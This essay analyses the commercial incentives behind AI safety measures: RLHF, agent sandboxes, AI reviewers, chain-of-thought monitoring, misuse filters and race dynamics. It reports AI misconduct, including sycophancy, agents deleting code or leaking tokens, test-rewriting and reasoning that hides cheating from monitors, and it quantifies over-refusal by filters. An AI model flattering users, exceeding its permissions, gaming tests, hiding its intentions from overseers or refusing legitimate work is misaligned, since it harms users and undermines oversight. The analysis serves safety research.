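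The paper contains no experiments. It shows that several earlier results are consistent with the geometry, but Young says this isn't evidence, because other theories would fit those results too. The paper also makes testable predictions. Measuring the angles before alignment training should reveal which abilities will suffer most. The tax on arithmetic and translation should shrink as models grow, because large models have more room to keep unrelated things apart. The tax on persuasive writing and chemistry should level off above zero. Persuading a reader takes much the same skills as manipulating one, so even a much larger model wouldn't separate them.

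Even if the predictions hold, the theory covers only small changes and average behaviour, not deliberate attacks. It also assumes that developers know which direction is safe. If they have picked the wrong one, they can move a long way along it without any trade-off and end up no safer.

### When people prefer flattery

RLHF trains a model to give answers that raters approve of, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. In a harmless example of raters' influence, Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to reward modesty about uncertain facts, and they suspect this is partly why the model hedged about obvious ones. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

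The training can also exaggerate raters' mild preferences. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and raters choose the flattering one 60% of the time. The reward model will score it about 0.4 points higher. A model that maximised the reward formula exactly, with β at 0.02, would multiply the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.4/0.02), or about 500 million. Real training stops long before that point but pushes in the same direction.

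In April 2025 OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, three days after releasing it, because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Before the release, the update had done well in automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

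The withdrawal shows that flattery can hurt a developer when it is blatant enough for users to mock in public. The trial results are more worrying because they suggest that ordinary customer feedback favoured the worse model, so a model whose flattery was slightly less obvious might not have been withdrawn.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own, people who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

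The experiments measured what people said they would do after a short exchange, not what they paid for over months. Flattery also doesn't always increase trust. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), an experiment with 224 people, agreeing with users raised their trust in a cool-mannered chatbot but lowered it in an already friendly one, apparently because the agreement seemed insincere. Still, if the result of Cheng and colleagues holds in ordinary use, flattery raises b while doing harm. Some of that harm falls on the user, who doesn't notice it, and some on the other person in the quarrel, who isn't a customer.

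Another complication is that the paying customer may be a business. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a model to maximise the time people spend on its platform. RLHF can align a model with that goal as easily as with any other.

### The case for negative alignment taxes

Advocates of negative alignment taxes accept that RLHF is imperfect and treat it as a proof of concept. They argue that the commercial pressure toward more powerful AI is too strong to stop, so the safety techniques most likely to survive are those that companies need in order to compete. Some call such a technique an "alignment windfall", an investment that helps align future AI and also raises the company's profits within about a year. One of their examples is an AI research assistant that breaks a question into small steps people can check. Customers buy it for its reliability because they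 stake their reputations on its answers.

Advocates of windfalls add that start-ups rarely look more than a few months ahead, and that a company that finds a windfall has reason to keep it secret. Public research could therefore change what companies do just by identifying windfalls for them.

AE Studio lists ten papers as evidence that alignment work improves performance. The best of them fit the claim fairly well. In one, giving a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, rather than only on the final answer, improved its mathematics and made its reasoning easier to follow. Other examples are weaker. One method makes a model better at planning by generating and recombining many candidate answers, but it is hard to see what makes it an alignment technique. The list also includes the work of Lin and colleagues, which reduced the performance loss from alignment but did not find a performance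 gain. AE Studio wants more funding for neglected alignment research, including the kind it does, so it has an incentive to define alignment broadly.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that a technique that makes AI more valuable also brings in more money and speeds up the development of systems that nobody knows how to align. Defenders usually reply that development will continue quickly anyway, so it is better if some safety comes with it. This reply is persuasive for a minor improvement that would hardly change the pace, but less so for RLHF, which raised customers' satisfaction as much as a hundredfold increase in model size and helped make chatbots a mass product.

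Critics also argue that RLHF removes only the bad behaviour people can recognise, so a model may seem safer than it is. Defenders answer that without such training, today's models would give dangerous help to anyone who asked. Both claims can be true, in which case how a developer tests for hidden problems matters more than how pleasant the model has become.

Another objection is that a technique can improve both safety and capability without favouring safe systems over unsafe ones. Suppose an unsafe model is worth 100 to its developer and a safe one 80. If a new technique adds 30 to the value of each, they are worth 130 and 110, and the developer still gains 20 by choosing the unsafe one. RLHF seems to work like this, because a developer can tell raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harm, and the product will probably be at least as capable as one trained to avoid harm.

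The advocates reply that they want techniques whose safety itself produces the benefit. If the technique added 30 only to the safe model, that model would be worth 110 compared with 100, and even a selfish developer would choose it. Rust comes close, because the same compiler checks prevent memory errors and save reviewers' time. For AI, the advocates suggest building concern for other people into a system's goals, on the theory that social skill depends on it. Nobody has yet shown that this would make a leading model more capable.

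Evidence from existing models supports the critics. If safety came with capability, equally capable models should be about equally safe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks, found large differences between developers whose models were similarly capable. On its safety scale, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok-4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. Among the first 21 models audited, the more capable ones tended to be less misaligned (a correlation of −0.45), but across 40 models the correlation was only −0.16. The difference between these correlations could be due to chance, so the link may be stronger than −0.16. The differences between developers are stronger evidence, and they suggest that safety still depends on what each company decides to spend on it.

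The last objection is that some trade-offs between safety and capability will remain whatever anyone invents. *Safety-capabilities tradeoff dials are inevitable in AGI* (2021), an essay about future AI as capable as people, compares them to dials. For example, a developer has to decide how long to test a system before using it and how often the system must wait for a person's approval. Less testing and fewer approvals will always be faster, so a competitor can always gain speed by cutting them a little further.

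Advocates of negative taxes mostly accept this trade-off, but claim that a good technique can make a system both safer and more capable wherever the developer sets the balance between safety and helpfulness. Sun and colleagues faced the trade-off when they gave their model extra training on harmless requests. The training cut wrongful refusals from 47.7% to 22.3%, but it also lowered the average share of safe answers on two safety tests from 99.0% to 96.1%. Both versions are far safer than the original model, which scored 51.7%. Still, a developer that loses customers over refusals, and pays for little of the harm, has good reason to keep trading safety for fewer refusals.

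## Confining AI agents and reading their reasoning

An AI agent takes actions, such as editing files and running commands, instead of only answering questions. If a coding agent deletes the wrong files, the loss usually falls on the customer running it, whereas a shop bears the loss when a chatbot explains how to shoplift. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists mistakes agents made inside the company. One misread an instruction and deleted code from a shared server, another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to restructure a live database. Customers who worry about such mistakes will pay to limit what an agent can do, but they have less reason to pay for ways to find out why it acts as it does.

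### How a sandbox works

A sandbox is a set of limits that the computer's operating system enforces on a program. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent:

- **Files.** The agent can change files in the folder where it is working, but not elsewhere.
- **Network.** All its connections pass through a separate program outside the sandbox, which allows only approved sites and asks the user about any new one.

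Each limit depends on the other. An agent with open network access could send the user's secret keys to a stranger, and an agent that could change any file could break out of the sandbox and gain network access. Both limits also apply to any program the agent starts. They hold whether the agent has made a mistake or is following a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page or file for the agent to read.

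Without a sandbox, the user's judgment is the main protection against a bad command, so the agent has to ask permission before running almost anything. Inside a sandbox, a command can at worst damage the project folder, and programmers can usually restore their code from an earlier version. The agent therefore needs to ask only before acting outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%.

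OpenAI has published a more detailed breakdown for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but a second AI model reviewed them instead, approving 713 and refusing 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other three. OpenAI says that adding the reviewer reduced interruptions roughly 200-fold overall.

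A third figure comes from Cursor, which makes a popular code editor. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026) reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The three percentages can't be used to rank the products, because each depends on how often the agent asked for permission before it was sandboxed and on what its sandbox allows. All three show a reduction, but they come from companies describing their own products.

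Companies also sell sandboxes as a way to save time. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* says the feature keeps the existing level of security and improves the product by interrupting people less. Docker, which sells sandboxes for several companies' agents, advertises productivity first and protection from damage second. As with Rust's compiler checks, the same mechanism prevents harm and saves time. The code editor Zed now sandboxes its agent's commands by default, and OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes rules that require a sandbox for the company's own use of Codex. Sandboxes are fairly easy to adopt because operating systems already supply the main parts, and Anthropic has published its version for anyone to use.

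Tighter confinement creates more practical problems. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and many tasks need network access. Anthropic ran Cowork, its agent for office workers, in a full virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) because most of those users can't judge whether a command is dangerous. It found that any failure during the virtual machine's startup made the whole product unusable, and it moved part of the agent back outside. Corporate security teams also complained that their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

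### When users stop reading the prompts

Claude Code originally asked for permission before nearly every change or command. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they were willing to say no when a question seemed worth reading.

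In a more direct test, a research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people protecting their own files would probably do better. But the low stakes can't explain the decline, because they were the same throughout each session.

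Many users turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that about half of active command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without asking. These rules often allow any Python program to run, and a Python program can do almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit in a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI. One settings file let the agent start an unrestricted copy of itself without asking.

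A sandbox, like a sprinkler, works without the fresh decision that permission prompts and seat belts require every time. But some useful actions have to cross the sandbox's boundary, and both companies now use an AI reviewer instead of the user to approve or block them. Anthropic's version, called auto mode, became the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%.

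Evidence from real use also favours the reviewer, but less conclusively. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or kind of work. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more finished software. Still, Anthropic thought the feature valuable enough to stop charging most Claude Code users for the computing it needs.

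The reviewer's settings show how customers' patience limits safety. Anthropic built it in two stages and tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped:

| Version of the reviewer | Ordinary actions it blocked | Overstepping actions it missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

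The second stage cuts wrongful blocks from 85 to 4 per 1,000 ordinary actions, but it also makes the reviewer miss more than twice as many dangerous actions. Anthropic chose to use both stages, which was probably right even for safety, since people whose agent is wrongly blocked 85 times per 1,000 ordinary actions will go back to bypassing the checks. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully.

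### Reasoning that developers can read

Developers, or a second model, can read a reasoning model's chain of thought (the steps it writes out before answering) to find out how it reached its answer. For example, a coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. The result would look like success, but the reasoning may contain the plan to cheat. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how well a monitor can predict something about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. It used 13 kinds of test, and monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and answers.

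Developers have a commercial reason to read an agent's reasoning, because customers don't want an agent that fakes its results. They may also be tempted to penalise the model during training whenever its reasoning reveals cheating. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, found that a little of this training made agents more capable and better behaved. With too much, the agents still cheated at a significant rate but no longer revealed their intentions in their reasoning. A developer that wants to keep the reasoning informative may therefore have to forgo a training method that seems to work, a sacrifice the paper calls a "monitorability tax".

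Readability can also change when nobody is trying to affect it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examined reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. This training can make reasoning more readable without extra work, but it doesn't do so reliably. Letting the model write more during training sometimes improved its performance while reducing the gain in readability, and training on extremely hard problems produced almost no gain in readability. A developer that chooses its training methods only by performance could lose readability without noticing.

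### What readable reasoning costs

In a 2025 study, OpenAI researchers used the term "monitorability tax" for a cost that arises each time a model runs. They trained a family of models, the largest with about 100 times as much initial training compute as the smallest, then gave them all the same further training in mathematics, science and coding. A smaller model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. A larger model does more calculation for each word it writes, so more of its work can happen without appearing in the text.

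The small model needs more computing power in total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large model uses 10 units of computing per 1,000 words of reasoning and solves a problem in 1,000 words, while a small model uses 3 units per 1,000 words but needs 5,000 words. The readable answer then takes 15 units instead of 10, a tax of 50%. The developer could instead use the 5 extra units to let the large model reason for longer. OpenAI found that this would make the answers slightly better but much harder to monitor, so the tax can also be a small loss of capability. The study trained each model only once and measured capability in the same subjects it had trained them on, so the size of the tax could be quite different elsewhere.

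Reading the reasoning costs money too. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports OpenAI's estimate that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. At that rate, monitoring the small model in the example would take another 3 units, for a total of 18, or 80% more than running the large model unmonitored. OpenAI said that the cost reflects internal research and that it would not pass the cost on to customers. It has a selfish reason to pay, because the agents it runs internally put its own files and systems at risk.

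That reason might not be enough if less readable models became much cheaper or better. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year running a readable model and could get the same performance from an unreadable one for $70 million. Readability then pays for itself only if it is worth at least $30 million a year to the developer in bugs found and embarrassments avoided. If it is worth only $10 million, the developer has to give up profit or charge more to cover the other $20 million. The readable model here costs 43% more to run, and Leike thought even 10% might be prohibitive.

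Customers are unlikely to cover the difference, partly because they often can't see what they would be paying for. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of the controls AI companies offer, notes that OpenAI gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning but not the reasoning itself, and that some Claude models omit it by default. A summary can be clear even if the original is not, so customers can't judge how readable the reasoning is, just as Akerlof's buyers can't judge the condition of a used car.

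The popularity of AI reviewers doesn't create demand for monitoring reasoning either. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but, by design, none of the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decisions. The reviewer would work just as well on an agent whose reasoning nobody could read. Anthropic describes blocking actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary, but customers can buy the first without the second.

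Models' reasoning already seems to be getting harder to read. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than earlier models, and warns of a race to the bottom between developers. OpenAI attributes the decline to greater capability, not to a decision to sacrifice readability, but the essay argues that capability can't explain all of it. If OpenAI is right, developers will tend to sacrifice more with each generation to keep reasoning readable, because more capable models can do more without writing it down.

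### Interpretability as a product

Interpretability, the study of the numbers a model computes internally rather than the text it writes, could become a substitute for readable reasoning. OpenAI lists monitoring internal activity among the alternatives it is investigating, but *Astra is hard to monitor* says the company does not yet rely on such methods.

Probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal numbers, have commercial appeal because they can save money. The model computes those numbers anyway, so a probe can be much cheaper than a second language model that rereads all the text. In 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire described its work with Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, on probes that detect personal information in messages to Rakuten's AI assistant. It found them far cheaper to run than a language model doing the same job. Goodfire sells this kind of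 work, but the saving is plausible and Rakuten had an ordinary business need.

Claude Code also uses what Anthropic calls a probe to look for prompt injections in the web pages and files an agent reads. Anthropic does not say whether the probe reads a model's internal activity, so it may not be an example of interpretability. Its benefit is also hard to isolate. In an outside test that Anthropic commissioned, no attack succeeded against its latest models in auto mode, but only about one in 1,100 succeeded with the permission checks bypassed, so there was little room for improvement.

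Detecting personal information is a narrow task with a known right answer. The larger hope is that interpretability will let developers find out whether a model has hidden goals, or repair a fault directly instead of retraining the model and hoping that fixes it. Both abilities would be valuable to developers, but the savings from cheap detectors are not evidence that either is achievable soon.

### What customers won't pay for

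AI reviewers judge an action partly by whether the user asked for it. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI's reviewer approves somewhat risky actions if the user explicitly requested them, and that it aims to prevent serious harm to "the user or organization". This is sensible when a customer wants to delete an old database, but it gives much less protection to outsiders whom a customer's request would harm.

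Trębacz and colleagues also warn that the reviewer doesn't protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make requests that look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. They recommend monitoring the model's reasoning as well. For most customers, though, this danger is more remote than the danger of losing a folder.

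Suppose a session with an agent costs $5 in computing, and monitoring its reasoning adds 20%, or $1. If one session in 1,000 would otherwise destroy $2,000 worth of the customer's work, and monitoring prevents it, monitoring saves the customer an average of $2 per session, so the customer will pay for it. Suppose the agent also does something in one session in a million that costs outsiders $10 million. Preventing that is worth an average of $10 per session to society, five times as much as protecting the customer's work. But if the customer would have to pay for only 5% of the damage, preventing it is worth only 50 cents per session to the customer, who wouldn't pay $1 for monitoring for that reason alone.

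Experience won't change the customer's mind either. A company that runs 1,000 sessions a year would see one such case every 1,000 years on average. A developer whose customers run 100 million sessions a year would see about 100 cases a year, so it has far more reason than any single customer to pay for monitoring, if victims can trace the harm back to the developer.

Sandboxes give outsiders some protection, because an agent without network access can't attack anyone else's computer. But the customer decides which sites the agent may reach, and each additional site makes the agent more useful. The customer will weigh that benefit against the risk to their own files, and has little reason to consider the risk to anyone else.

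## Filters against dangerous misuse of AI

If a chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims are strangers who may never have used the chatbot. Developers try to prevent this with misuse filters, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the main model's answers. The developer pays to run the filter, and users lose out when it blocks harmless work. The leading developers install filters even though strangers get nearly all the benefit, contrary to what the adoption rule would suggest.

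### How a filter screens requests and answers

Training teaches a model to refuse many dangerous requests, but people can often trick it into answering. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested Anthropic's Claude on attempts to trick it into helping with chemical weapons. The model resisted 14% of the attempts on its own and more than 95% with a filter.

Anthropic builds and uses a filter of this kind in four steps:

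1. The developer writes rules about what the model may and may not help with. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, but helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model uses the rules to write large numbers of example requests and answers, both harmless and harmful.
3. A smaller model learns from the examples to score how likely a text is to be harmful.
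4. When a customer uses the main model, this smaller model reads the request and then the answer as it appears. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

A low threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic's first prototype prioritized safety and refused about 44% of the traffic from Claude's website, which would have made the product almost unsellable.

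*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's later design, which works in two stages. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal numbers and needs little computation, checks every exchange. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a filter that needs more computation and reads the request and the answer together. The probe can raise many false alarms because each one leads to a second check, not a refusal. On a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations for each word or part of a word. A separate model with only 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion calculations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

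OpenAI also filters in two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast filter picks out texts about biology, and a slower one checks only those.

Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's new filter and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. The new rate is lower, but with only one weakness found, the difference could be due to chance.

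### The cost per million requests

Sharma and colleagues found that their filter increased computing by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives figures of roughly 1% and 0.05% for the new one. If each conversation in the 2025 study counts as one request, a million requests would cost:

| | 2025 filter | 2026 filter |
|---|---|---|
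| Extra computing, measured in ordinary requests | 237,000 | about 10,000 |
| Refusals by the filter | 3,800 | 500 |

The drop in computing is well supported. Cunningham and colleagues report that the new filter uses 3.5% as much computing as the older one. Since the older filter added 23.7%, the new one adds about 0.8%. Jan Leike, a co-author of both papers, once suggested that even a 10% alignment tax might be prohibitive. The overhead has gone from more than twice that level to about a tenth of it.

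The drop in refusals is less certain. The 2025 figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic says the increase was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of only 0.073% for the older design on customers' traffic. Compared with that rate, the new filter reduced refusals by about a third, rather than the 87% that Anthropic reports.

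Most of the remaining refusals are probably mistakes. If ten requests in a million are dangerous and the filter catches all ten, the other 490 requests it refuses are harmless.

To see how cost affects adoption, suppose a developer handles a billion requests a year, spends 1 cent on computing for each, and loses 50 cents of business each time it refuses one. The 2025 filter would cost it $4.3 million a year, with $2.4 million in computing and $1.9 million in lost business. The 2026 filter would cost $350,000. Suppose also that either filter lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 10,000, which is worth $10 million a year to the public. A developer with $5 billion in assets could pay for at most 5% of the damage, so either filter would save it at most $500,000 a year. It would therefore install the 2026 filter but not the 2025 one.

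### Blocking a whole subject

The low refusal rates apply to filters for a narrow range of questions about weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic released a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, with much broader filters. They covered offensive hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When one of these filters flags a request, an older and less capable Claude model answers instead, which is usually better for the user than a refusal. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, or fewer than 50,000 per million. That figure isn't directly comparable with the refusal rates, because a session can contain many requests.

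Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company blocked almost all biology at first because dangerous work can look just like medical research. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom. Another reason was that Anthropic's tests indicated Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help that was unavailable elsewhere.

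The filter's excessive blocking annoyed users. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it became a running joke and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. The filter therefore reduced b, Anthropic's gain in savings and sales.

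In August Anthropic rewrote the biology rules and retrained the filter, which Anthropic's own tests found reduced biology-related switches to the older model by about 85%. The next month it said that some users would see roughly 60% fewer interventions over cybersecurity. A filter can become less intrusive by getting better at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones, or just by letting more of both through. Anthropic says it checked that the new biology filter still generally caught harmful requests, but it has not published a figure for how much protection, if any, it gave up.

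An outside test suggests that better judgment is possible. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often three Claude models refused to assess biological sequences, some of them toxins and some harmless:

| Model | Refused toxins | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Opus refused toxins nearly as often as Sonnet but refused harmless sequences less than a fifth as often. Some of these refusals may come from the models' own training rather than from a separate filter.

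### Why developers install filters

One reason companies use filters is their own safety policies. Sharma and colleagues describe their filter as part of Anthropic's commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. Once a company has decided not to release a model without protection, a filter has commercial value because it lets the company start selling the model. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. But that value depends on the policy, which the company can change.

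Governments can also restrict models with weak filters, which costs developers revenue. After Fable 5's launch, a method of getting past its safeguards prompted US export controls, and Anthropic temporarily suspended access to the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned with a new filter that blocks the method in over 99% of cases. A developer that has lost access to its market, or has watched a competitor lose it, has a strong reason to install a good filter even if no customer wants one.

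Reputation and fear of lawsuits probably matter too, but it's hard to say how much. Exxon's revenue rose after its oil spill, which suggests that customers often keep buying from a company that has harmed strangers. A biological attack traced to a particular chatbot would be far more frightening than an oil spill, and the government's response might hurt the developer more than losing customers would. Employees can also apply pressure by leaving. Leike has moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and a company that ignored misuse might lose researchers who could work elsewhere.

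The filter against copying is different because it protects the developer's own business. Anthropic argues that it also benefits outsiders, since copied models could be released without safeguards. But even a company that cared only about profit would want to stop competitors from copying its best model.

### When attackers can use another model

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that developers usually deploy the most capable models with built-in filters. The filters work when the model runs on the developer's computers, because every request has to pass through the filters. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its files, which anyone can download and alter. The developer can supply a filter and train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can run the model without the filter and retrain it to stop refusing.

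Open-weight models are not far behind the leading models at some kinds of hacking. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January 2026. On structured cybersecurity tasks, Kimi 2.5 was competitive with leading American models released one to two months earlier, though it was worse at finding and exploiting software flaws. The evaluation is weaker evidence about biology, where the gap could be larger or smaller.

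Suppose 100 people want an AI system's help with an attack, and a filter stops 95 of them. If 80 of those 95 switch to an equally capable model with no filter, the filter has prevented only 15 attacks. But the developer's own model has helped with only five attacks, so the filter protects the developer's reputation much better than it protects the public. The public benefit depends on what other developers do, much as a freight car's air brake was of little use if the cars ahead of it had none.

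A filter achieves more when its model is well ahead of the others. If Fable 5 could give help that no other model could, blocking that help did a lot to prevent misuse until an equally capable unfiltered model appeared. Software makers could use that time to fix flaws.

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* describes attack software that lets AI agents do much of the work. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that attackers combine this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to commercial models through the models' programming interfaces (APIs). A filter may still screen those requests, but the developer no longer knows who is making them,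 so attackers are harder to ban.

The NCSC's account fits the idea that attackers go where the filters are weakest, but it doesn't prove that they switched because of filters, since cheap models would attract them anyway. The agency was also certain that defenders could cope with most of what it had seen. The attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Biological attacks are harder to defend against, because people can't protect themselves from a new virus by installing an update.

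A developer can't tell from its own records how much misuse its filter prevents. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid its monitoring. A fall in misuse at one company could mean that attackers have given up or gone elsewhere.

### Access for researchers and defenders

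Critics of strict filters can point out that wrongful refusals also harm the users who are refused. The earlier example counted only the developer's loss of 50 cents in business per refusal. Suppose one refusal in ten also costs a researcher an hour of work worth $50. The 2025 filter's 3.8 million refusals a year would then cost researchers $19 million, more than the $10 million the public gains from a lower risk of disaster. The 2026 filter's 500,000 refusals would cost them $2.5 million, so that filter would be worth having.

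In cybersecurity, a filter can even favor attackers over defenders. A defender looking for a flaw may make the same request as an attacker, and Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that its generally available models block most cybersecurity work. An attacker who uses an unfiltered open model is unaffected, while a defender who obeys the rules has to work without the best tools.

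Developers can reduce this problem by checking who the user is. Since October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three levels of access, with looser filters for security professionals who qualify. All three levels include Anthropic's most capable models. Through Project Glasswing, organisations that protect critical software can use Claude Mythos, a version without the cybersecurity restrictions. The Life Sciences Verification Program similarly gives biologists filters that allow more biology-related work.

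Vetting takes time, and it may suit a large security company better than a volunteer who maintains a free software library. Credentials are also weak evidence of intentions. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. A vetting programme that checked only qualifications might have approved some of them, so the developer still has to monitor approved users. To catch misuse spread across many requests, Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. Some business customers want suppliers to keep no data, and according to Axios, Anthropic introduced safeguards in September meant to give them equivalent protection.

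## Delaying AI training or release for safety

Misuse filters have become cheap to run, but holding back a whole model delays the developer, and competitors can release models in the meantime and take its customers. A developer can pause training, which delays its next model, or finish a model and decide not to release it. OpenAI did both in 2026. Anthropic had promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind, but it withdrew that promise.

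### The race argument

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models the problem as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The probability that the winner's system causes a disaster is 1 minus the team's level of care.

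The result depends on how much the teams mind losing, which is called enmity in the model. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy for a competitor to build a safe system as to build one itself, and at 1, it considers a competitor's victory as bad as a disaster. If two teams know each other's skill, the leader can take a level of care equal to its lead divided by the enmity. If it took any more, the other team would cut its own care far enough to win. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's level of care is 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the enmity is 0.5, its level of care rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

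The model also implies that adding teams can make a disaster more likely, and that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's abilities. But it assumes that one winner takes everything, which has not been true of the chatbot market so far.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield apply similar reasoning to ordinary business competition in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They accept that customers, liability and regulation give companies some reason to be careful, but argue that competition to be first can still push each company to spend less on safety than they would all prefer.

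An example with two firms shows how this can happen. Each firm either delays its next model to make it safer or rushes it out. The first number in each pair is firm A's gain and the second is firm B's:

| | B delays | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| **A rushes** | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

If firm B delays, firm A gets 10 by rushing and 8 by delaying. If B rushes, A gets 5 by rushing and 3 by delaying. A therefore does better by rushing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both firms rush and get 5 each, although they would have had 8 each if both had delayed.

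Now suppose rushing carries a penalty of 3. If B delays, A gets 7 by rushing and 8 by delaying. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 3 by delaying. Delaying is now the better choice in both cases, so both firms delay and neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 2 would have the same effect.

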